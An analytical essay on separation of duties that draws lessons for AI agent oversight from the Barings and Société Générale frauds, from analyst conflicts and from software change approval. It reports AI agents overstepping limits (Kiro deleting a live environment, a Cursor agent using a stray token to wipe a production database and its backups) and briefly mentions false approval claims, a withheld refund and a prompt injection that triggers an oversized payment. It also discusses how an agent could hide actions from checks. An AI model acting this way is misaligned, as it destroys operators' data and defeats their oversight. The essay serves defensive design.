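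This division is less visible to users than a choice between two tools, but it provides a stronger check. Users of Operator and deep research could pick the wrong agent, and nothing checked their choice. In auto mode, the acting agent can't choose its reviewer, write the reviewer's instructions or defend its actions to the reviewer. It also keeps all the information it has gathered, some of which would be lost in handing a plan to a separate executor. The reviewer may still make the same mistakes as the acting agent, particularly if both are versions of the same model.

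Both companies still leave some checks to people. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI's wallet requires the user's authorisation for each purchase.

If the shop's refund assistant worked like auto mode, it could assess the kettle claim and send the money without asking the employee. Suppose she had told it to refund the $40 kettle if the policy allowed, and an instruction planted in the customer's email led it to try to send $4,000. The reviewer would not have read the email, but it could compare the payment with her request and block it. If the assistant had instead misread the returns policy and wrongly approved the refund, the payment would match the $40 in her request, and the reviewer would probably allow it.

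## Finance: Barings, Société Générale and the separation of research from banking

Banks have long had one employee check what another does with the money. A trader in the front office buys and sells, while a separate back office records each trade, confirms it with the other party and handles the payments. Barings collapsed in 1995 after letting one man run both offices. Société Générale kept them apart and still lost €4.9 billion in 2008 because of one trader. In 2003, American regulators penalised ten investment firms whose interest in winning banking business had biased their advice to investors.

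### Barings: one man in charge of both offices

Nick Leeson was general manager, head trader and head of the back office at Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of Britain's oldest merchant bank. He traded futures, contracts whose value follows a price or an index, such as the Nikkei 225 index of Japanese shares. Exchanges in Singapore and Osaka both offered Nikkei futures. When their prices differed slightly, Leeson was supposed to buy on the cheaper exchange and sell the same amount on the other. The two positions would offset each other, so a fall in the market should have cost Barings very little.

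Almost from his arrival in 1992, Leeson also bet on the direction of the market without permission, and lost money. Summarizing the official inquiry, the Chancellor told the British Parliament that the hidden losses exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million a year later, and reached £827 million after the collapse in February 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The group's recorded capital was only about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

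*Not Just One Man*, a case study that quotes the inquiry at length, explains how Leeson used his two jobs together:

1. In July 1992 he set up account 88888 as an error account, a place for trades that staff cannot reconcile immediately. He had a systems consultant remove it from the daily reports to London.
2. He put his unauthorised trades in this account, which kept their losses out of his official results.
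3. He traded between account 88888 and the official accounts at the market price, so Barings was both buyer and seller.
4. He told the settlement staff to change the prices of these trades in the bank's own records. The official accounts then showed a profit, and account 88888 took an equal loss.
5. When the exchange demanded deposits to cover his losing positions, he asked London for the money.

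On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 contracts from an official account at an index level of 17,810, but the bank's records gave the level as 18,815. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the false price created a profit of about ¥1.5 billion in the official account. Five such trades in one week moved a net ¥2.2 billion, more than $20 million at the time. Barings believed that Leeson had earned it £28.5 million in 1994, when he had lost £185 million.

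A trader with no power over the back office would have found the fourth step difficult. An independent head of settlement would have had the exchange's prices and would not have been obliged to change them. The first step would also have been harder, because someone else would have had to explain why an account was missing from the reports.

Leeson had clerks enter the false prices and brokers on the exchange floor carry out the trades between accounts. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reports that inspectors appointed by Singapore's government described him as dominating his staff, and that the brokers told the inspectors they only did as he instructed. Several people handled each false trade, but they all took orders from Leeson, who had proposed it.

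### The warning in 1994

Barings' internal auditors identified the problem in August 1994, six months before the collapse. In their report, they called Leeson's control of both offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, and approving the reconciliations of Barings' records with those of the exchange and the banks it used.

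A regional manager, Simon Jones, told the auditors that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect". According to *Not Just One Man*, he never gave up any of them, and nobody senior in London checked. The auditors had also wanted an experienced person to run the back office. Management replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

Acting on the audit would probably have saved the bank. About three-quarters of the £827 million loss came in the first two months of 1995, after an earthquake in Kobe pushed Japanese shares down and Leeson greatly increased his bets. The Reserve Bank of Australia believes Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of 1994.

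The Board of Banking Supervision published its official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, in July 1995. *Bank of England offloads blame for Barings collapse*, by Eisenhammer, Brown and Willcock, quotes its finding that Leeson's activities went undetected because of a failure of "internal controls of the most basic kind". The Board told managers that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any system of control. It also told them to understand the businesses they run, make clear who is responsible for each, set up independent risk management and act quickly on auditors' warnings.

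These other recommendations matter because London could have caught Leeson even without a separate back office in Singapore. A file that still reached London contained information about account 88888, but nobody analysed it. Leeson's office often asked for money in round sums, split equally between the bank's own trades and its clients'. The group treasurer, Tony Hawes, thought this "quite too much of a coincidence" but blamed poor bookkeeping. When the Singapore exchange wrote in January 1995 to complain about a shortfall of some $116 million in account 88888, Jones let Leeson draft the reply.

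Leeson's two roles therefore explain how he hid the losses better than why Barings kept paying for them. Singapore's inspectors accused the chief executive, Peter Norris, and a regional manager, James Bax, of concealing the importance of a £50 million discrepancy that outside auditors had found. Both men denied it. If the inspectors were right, even an independent back office might have reported the problem to managers who did not want to hear about it.

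### Société Générale: two offices and 93 alerts

After the Barings scandal, banks added a middle office, which sits in the trading room and monitors traders more directly than the back office does, according to an École de Paris du management seminar comparing the two scandals. Société Générale had both offices, but Jérôme Kerviel had worked in the middle office before he became a trader, so he knew what its staff checked and when.

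Kerviel's authorised work carried little risk, but from 2005 he also placed hidden bets, which grew much larger in 2007. *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's own inspection report, puts his hidden position at €30 billion at the end of October 2007. He closed it by the end of the year and made €1.5 billion in 2007, a profit he also had to hide because his authorised work could never have earned so much. In January 2008 he bet €49 billion on a rise in share indexes. The bank discovered this on 20 January and sold the position over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. The 2007 profit reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion.

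Unlike Leeson, Kerviel could not order the back office to alter its records. Instead, he entered fictitious trades in the trading system to offset his real ones. If he had bought €1 billion of futures, he could record a fictitious sale of the same amount, and his overall position would look close to zero. His manager checked that the desk stayed within its risk limit of €125 million, and with the fictitious trades counted, it usually did.

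A fictitious trade has no real buyer or seller to confirm it, so Kerviel had to cancel each one before anyone asked for confirmation. He chose types of entry that the bank checked late:

| Type of false entry | When the bank checked it |
|---|---|
| A trade whose other party was blank or "pending" | When the middle office asked about differences between the trading and back-office systems |
| A trade with one of the bank's own subsidiaries | Once a month |
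| A trade with a start date weeks away | A few days before that date |
| A provision, which adjusts the calculated value of a position | At the end of the month |

Société Générale counted 947 fictitious trades that hid Kerviel's positions. Of these, 743 (78%) named no real counterparty. Some of those with a blank field may have been honest mistakes, but the inspectors considered the great majority fictitious. Kerviel also made 115 other entries, mostly paired purchases and sales at different prices, to hide profits he had already made.

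At least nine false provisions hid further earnings. The bank's procedures normally reserved provisions for trading assistants, but its software did not stop traders from entering them. The separation therefore depended partly on traders following an instruction, as in a plan mode where an agent is told not to edit files but still has the editing tool.

The inspectors found that control staff had mostly followed their procedures, with only three lapses in controls that could have revealed the fraud. But the procedures did not require anyone to check cancelled trades, trades with distant start dates or positions that were very large before offsetting, and staff seldom looked further than the procedures required. According to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, Kerviel's trades set off 93 alerts, and staff were too ready to accept his explanations.

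One of the last alerts shows how this happened. On 7 January 2008, the risk department's system showed a very high exposure to an outside firm because of eight fictitious trades. The next day an employee asked Kerviel about them, and he replied that they reflected a late adjustment and he would soon rebook them. The employee later admitted to not understanding the answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January. The warning disappeared from the system the following day, and the risk department treated the matter as closed.

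The accounting department, however, had received its own copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and Kerviel's cancellation of the eight trades had apparently not changed that copy. When the department ran the calculation a week later, the trades were still there and the result was far too high. Kerviel sent a colleague two forged emails about trades on 18 January, but by then his explanations no longer ended the enquiry, and the check finally exposed him.

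### How the separation broke down

In some places the separation existed only on paper. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody replaced him until April. During that time Kerviel built up a position of more than €5 billion, and in March he himself approved the earnings figures for his main account. His next manager could consult a database of all the day's trades. Société Générale's inspectors say that checking it would have revealed the fraud, but the manager trusted his traders to answer questions instead.

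The inspectors also found signs that a trading assistant had colluded with Kerviel. The assistant worked for the operations division, not for the traders, because his job included the first check on their work. Yet he entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The bank could not question him during the criminal investigation, so it left the courts to decide whether he had been an accomplice.

His behaviour would have weakened the check even if he was innocent. In July 2007 the middle office asked him to explain a discrepancy. He asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged, so the middle office received Kerviel's explanation from someone who appeared independent of Kerviel.

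Mediapart reports that Kerviel said his superiors knew what he was doing, and that they denied it. The bank's inspectors found no evidence that his managers knew of the fraud or the size of his positions. But the inspectors were the bank's own staff, and careless managers would embarrass the bank less than complicit ones, so their finding is not the most impartial evidence. On either account, the people with the power to stop him had information that should have made them look closer.

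Leeson and Kerviel each deceived their banks for about two and a half years. Société Générale had separate offices but discovered the fraud no sooner than Barings did, although Kerviel had to do far more work than Leeson to stay hidden. The two cases show that separation needs records the trader can't alter and people who pursue an alert until someone other than the trader has answered it. They can't show how many frauds separation prevents, because there is no inquiry when a trader never attempts fraud or the back office stops him on the first day.

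### Analysts with an interest in the deal

The third case involved a conflict of interest rather than secret trades. A large investment firm earns fees by helping companies sell shares, and may also employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. In the late 1990s, a firm could lose a valuable client over an unfavourable report, or use a favourable one to help win business.

In April 2003, American regulators announced a settlement with ten investment firms. In its *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused them of failing to ensure that their research was "independent and unbiased by investment banking interests". The payments listed in the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) add up to almost $1.4 billion. Regulators also barred two well-known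 analysts, Henry Blodget and Jack Grubman, from the industry for life.

Analysts wrote reports, bankers arranged the share sales, and investors decided for themselves whether to buy, so advice and action were already separate here in the sense that matters for agents. An investor could read a report carefully, place her own order and still lose money because the analyst's employer wanted to please the company. Asking her to confirm the order would not have helped, since the bias was in the information she used to decide.

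The remedies therefore dealt mainly with who could influence the analysts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allowed only people outside investment banking to supervise analysts or evaluate their pay. The settlement insulated research from banking within the ten firms. It also made them spend $432.5 million over five years on research from independent providers, as another SEC (2003) release explains, so investors could compare the firms' advice with advice from someone who had no share in the fee.

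Later studies found that the reforms reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared analysts' recommendations before and after the reforms. Afterwards, analysts whose firms did banking business with a company were no more likely than others to be optimistic about its shares, but they were still reluctant to be pessimistic. Recommendations became less informative overall. Optimistic ones became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative.

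The separation may have caused this loss of information, because analysts who talk less to bankers may know less about the companies they cover. But many firms also moved from five grades of recommendation to three at about the same time, and a coarser scale conveys less. The study covers several changes made together, so it is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that analysts' bias towards banking clients fell substantially at the firms in the settlement but persisted at banks outside it. The same general rules applied to both groups, so the settlement's stricter terms, or the experience of being punished, probably made much of the difference.

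### Testing the comparison with agents

Leeson and Kerviel both stood to gain from their deception. Barings planned to pay Leeson a bonus of about £450,000 for 1994, and Kerviel's hidden trades increased the official earnings on which his bonus depended. Neither a language model nor a second copy that reviews its work has a career or bonus to protect. They therefore lack the usual human reasons for collusion, although they may still share errors.

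It does not stop misleading behaviour, as the false claims of approval in Transluce's coding sessions showed. An instruction can also influence an agent much as a bonus influences a trader, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 withheld a customer's refund in the vending-machine test.

Some multi-agent designs resemble Leeson and his clerks more than a trader and an independent back office. If the online shop's refund assistant can start its own payment checker and write the checker's instructions, it controls the check on its own work, as Leeson did in Singapore.

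When Kerviel answered the alerts, Société Générale's staff accepted explanations they did not understand. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. But a reviewer that ignores explanations needs other evidence. A bank might call the other party to the trade, and the shop might check the courier's record of whether the kettle came back.

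The cancelled trades raise a problem for systems that skip review when an action is reversible, as L3M does. Kerviel could and did reverse all his fictitious trades. No single entry would have looked very harmful to someone who knew it would soon disappear, but together they hid €49 billion. An agent could similarly create a temporary record to satisfy a check and delete it afterwards, perhaps only because this was the quickest way to finish its task. Reviewing every reversible action would waste a lot of time. A quicker precaution is to record reversed actions in a log that the agent can't edit, and to search it for patterns such as repeated cancellations just before a check.

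Timing matters more for agents than for traders. Kerviel's fraud depended on the days or weeks between an entry and its check, and he had to replace the false trades by hand. A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, so even a daily reconciliation might find the damage long after it happened. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that Barings incurred a quarter of its eventual losses in a single day. Actions that can do that much harm have to be checked beforehand. For example, the shop could let its assistant pay small refunds immediately and reconcile them each evening, but hold anything above $200 until the checker had seen it.

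### An assistant with a commission

The analysts' conflict applies to agents most directly when a company earns money from what its assistant recommends. Suppose a company offers a free shopping assistant and collects a commission from sellers. A customer with a cracked kettle asks whether to have it repaired, request a refund or buy another. The company earns a commission only if she buys another.

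Splitting this assistant into an adviser that cannot make payments and a buyer that has no say in the advice would leave the commission in place. The adviser could still recommend a new kettle, she could confirm the purchase, and every permission check would pass. This conflict depends more on how the operator earns money than on the number of agents, so a single agent that both advises and buys would not have it if its operator earned the same whatever she decided.

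The reforms of 2003 suggest that a company that keeps the commission could stop its sales staff from writing the adviser's instructions or choosing its training goals, which are the nearest equivalents to supervising an analyst and setting his pay. The company would also have to be careful when choosing between versions of the assistant, because always keeping the one that brings in the most revenue may favour one that pushes purchases, even though nobody asked for that. A second opinion from an assistant with no commission would give the customer something to compare, much as the independent research did for investors.

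The finding that analysts remained reluctant to be pessimistic suggests also testing how readily a company's assistant advises customers to buy nothing. A check for excessive praise could miss that the assistant hardly ever does this. The company could give it cases in which a repair or a refund is clearly the better choice, and count how often the assistant recommends one.

### What financial regulators tell firms about agents

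In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended to authorise, and take so many steps that firms find it hard to trace how an agent reached a result. FINRA also warned that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, a problem similar to the analysts'.

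FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. These suggestions create no new rules, and they do not tell firms to separate the agent that advises from the one that acts. Tracking actions would address part of what went wrong at Société Générale. A human in the loop would be less reassuring there, since many people at the bank asked Kerviel the right question without stopping him.

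FINRA's existing rule on human supervision, Rule 3110, defines independence more precisely. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own activities, report to someone they supervise, or have that person determine their pay or continued employment. Leeson's back office would have failed this test because it reported to him. By analogy, a reviewing agent would also fail if the acting agent could start it, instruct it or shut it down.

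The rule allows exceptions for firms that are too small to comply, provided they document the reasons. Barings gave a similar excuse, that there was not enough work in Singapore for a full-time risk manager. That excuse is weaker for agents, because a reviewing model costs cents per decision, however few decisions there are. The larger expense is likely to be paying someone to follow up on the model's alerts.

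## Software operations: change approval and production access

Many companies separate writing a software change from releasing it to production, the live system that customers use. Researchers have surveyed thousands of technical staff about how this separation affects speed and reliability. Two accidents with coding agents, in December 2025 and April 2026, show what can happen when an agent's credential lets it skip the usual release process.

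### How a change reaches the live system

Suppose the shop's programmer has finished the code that records why customers return items. She opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her change into the main version of the code. In peer review, a colleague reads the change and approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections.

A larger company may also send the change to a change advisory board, a group of people outside the team who approve releases. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* explains that this kind of process suited "big changes that were few and far between". In DevOps, where developers and operations staff work closely together, teams release small changes often. If a team releases several times a day, a board that meets every two weeks delays a lot of work.

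The other two controls limit access. A company can withhold production credentials from developers, so that only operations staff can change the live system. It can also give the credentials to a deployment pipeline, software that automatically tests and releases each approved change, so that developers don't need them for routine releases.

### Whether outside approval prevents failures

The best-known evidence on approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme that Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim started in 2015. Almost 1,000 people answered the survey for DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). According to DORA's *Survey Questions*, they responded to statements such as "Production changes must be approved by an external body". They also reported how often their organisation released software, how long changes took to reach users, how long it took to recover from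 a failure, and what percentage of changes failed. The researchers used these four measures to sort teams into four performance groups.

People whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. The researchers found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data supported their explanation that it could do harm because slow approval leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches.

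Forsgren, Humble and Kim had reported a similar pattern in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. They wrote that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery but not with the share of changes that failed, and called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

That verdict is stronger than the evidence, because a survey at one point in time can't show whether the approval board or the failed releases came first. A company may have set up a board because its releases kept failing. DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals.

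The survey was also poor at detecting a fall in failures. Respondents chose from six ranges, the lowest being 0% to 15%, and the typical team in each of the top three groups chose that one. If a board had cut a team's failures from 12% to 4%, its answer would have been the same. An earlier survey, Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, had more than 9,200 responses and found no specific practice that correlated with the failure rate. The lack of a link with boards is therefore weak evidence that boards in particular don't work.

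The sample may also have favoured DevOps. DORA recruited people through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that its respondents were probably familiar with DevOps. DZone's *More Harm Than Good* adds that people who think well of themselves may give favourable answers to unrelated questions, so two answers can correlate even when neither thing causes the other.

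Forrester's *The New Change Management* supports part of DORA's conclusion. It reports that sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability, business results or the failure rate. But it also found that effective change management was associated with better availability, so the objection is to boards that review every change, not to change control in general.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined nearly a million changes at financial firms. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) reports that 1.6% of the changes caused incidents, and that in 2019 boards approved over 90% of those they reviewed, often without challenge. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA suggested that boards may do more to coordinate changes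 than to check their quality. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that boards fail to check quality, since few of the changes may have been bad.

These studies provide reasonable evidence that outside boards slow delivery, and weaker evidence that the boards fail to prevent harm. They don't show that a second person's review is useless. DORA recommends peer review as the alternative, but none of its published questions for 2019 covered it. The 2014 research did compare the two. Humble wrote in *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (Continuous Delivery, 2014) that outside approval, as opposed to peer review, slowed delivery and did "almost nothing to improve stability". The 2014 report measured stability by how quickly teams recovered from failures, not by how often changes failed.

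### Separation of duties without a board

Payment-card rules and other regulations often require someone other than the author to approve a change. Forsgren and colleagues argue that a company can satisfy these rules in two steps. First, someone who wasn't involved in writing the change, who can be on the same team, reviews it and records the approval. Second, the live system accepts only changes that have gone through the pipeline. Auditors then have a complete record of what changed, which tests ran, and who approved it and when.

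Peer review can take less time and effort than review by a board because a teammate already knows the code and nobody has to wait for a meeting. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Automation can also enforce limits that reviewers can't waive. For example, the pipeline could block a change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague had approved it.

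The second step is essential because a programmer with the production password can skip the review. For the same reason, an agent that writes code should not hold that password. The pipeline is ordinary software, much like the Actor in PostgresAI's design, and it releases only what has passed the earlier checks.

This arrangement keeps most of the advantages of a unified agent, because one agent can do all the work up to the release. The pipeline then receives the code itself instead of a summary, so nothing is lost in the hand-over. The reviewer may still need the agent's findings to judge whether the code does the right thing.

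Agents also make it harder to say who wrote a change. If a programmer tells an agent what to build and then approves its pull request, the log lists an author and a separate reviewer, even though she is approving a change she helped write. Under the rule that Forsgren and colleagues describe, one of her colleagues should review it.

### Whether human review can keep pace

Peer review depends on a limited number of reviewers, while agents can produce many more changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

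Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI review more of the work.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
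| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of changes had tripled, people were still reviewing more of them than before. The median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. These figures suggest that it is hard to increase the amount of detailed feedback each person gives. They don't prove that reviewers had stopped paying attention, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find no faults.

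Changes that received written comments also took longer. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to the final decision. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review, not because reviewers got faster.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss some defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

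This is the best evidence here for relying less on human review, and it is consistent with DORA, which did not find a benefit from extra approvals. But the evidence comes from one company with unusually favourable conditions, and a rare disaster can go unnoticed in an average. It also doesn't show that the AI reviewers caught the faults that people would have caught. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, models reviewing finished code were right only slightly more than half the time.

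Human review is also less common for some AI-written code in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

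Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change needed the most attention. Interviews suggested that developers may have adopted AI for review because the number of pull requests was growing.

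Since people can't examine everything closely, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review. DORA similarly lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake. The shop could let a new product description through after automated checks, but require a colleague to review a higher refund limit or a change that deletes customer records. Changes to the pipeline's own settings also need a colleague's review, because an agent that can edit those settings can remove the review requirement.

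### The Kiro outage

A rule requiring a colleague to approve certain changes works only if permissions enforce it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarised in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the radio station WIXX.

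Amazon confirmed an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and wrote that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, so the account of the deletion depends on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

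According to the newspaper's text, as quoted in Hacker News' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

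The two explanations are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent reportedly chose to delete. A person with the same access could have done it too, as Amazon argues, but might have looked for a less drastic fix. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but a request to the engineer who had given it the task would not have replaced the missing approval, because no independent person would have been involved.

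Amazon later added "mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards. The phrase could mean that a colleague reviews each change, or only the decision to give someone access. Reviewing access might have revealed that the engineer's permissions were too broad, but it would not stop an agent from deleting something its operator legitimately had permission to delete.

The sources disagree about whether this was an isolated case. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two outages, "small but entirely foreseeable", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

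### A stronger credential within reach

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gained access to production on its own and deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

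A summary of Crane's report on the news feed Bubbles gives the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before release.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
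4. It used the token to send Railway a deletion command, which took effect on the production volume without any confirmation.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

Accounts differ on the credential. The Bubbles summary describes a token created for adding and removing web domains but also able to delete production data. Hackread calls it a root token, meaning one with unrestricted access. Both could be right if the first describes the token's purpose and the second describes what it could do. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* states that the developer gave the model access to production. If the agent found the token by itself, that is true only in the loose sense that PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it.

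Crane and Railway both said the data had since been restored, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane's customers still had to cope with the disruption, which he described as a 30-hour crisis.

The agent was assigned to work in staging, but nothing at Railway enforced that. Railway received a valid token with permission to delete the volume, and its software could not detect that the agent was supposed to be testing something else. The operating system in Hardy's story of the confused deputy checked permissions in the same way.

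An agent's real permissions therefore include those of every credential it can find and use. If *R* is the set of those credentials and *P*(*c*) is the set of actions that credential *c* allows, the agent can take any action in

⋃ *P*(*c*), for all *c* in *R*.

An instruction to stay in staging affects which actions the agent attempts, but it doesn't change which ones the agent can take. One forgotten token can give it access to the whole production system. According to Crane, the agent later listed the safety rules it had broken. The list can't establish why the agent acted, but it suggests that PocketOS or Cursor had given it rules that failed to stop it, just as an instruction had failed to prevent the Replit deletion.

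Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor might not have helped. If the executor could read the same files and send commands to Railway, it could have found and used the same token. A unified agent with access only to staging credentials could still have made the same bad decision, but Railway would have refused to delete the production volume.

PocketOS could have kept its production credentials in a pipeline and out of any file the agent could read. Railway could have limited the token to managing domains, so that the agent couldn't have used it to delete data. A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it, for example because it required a person to log in separately. Backups in another location, under a different credential, would have protected the data even if all these controls had failed.
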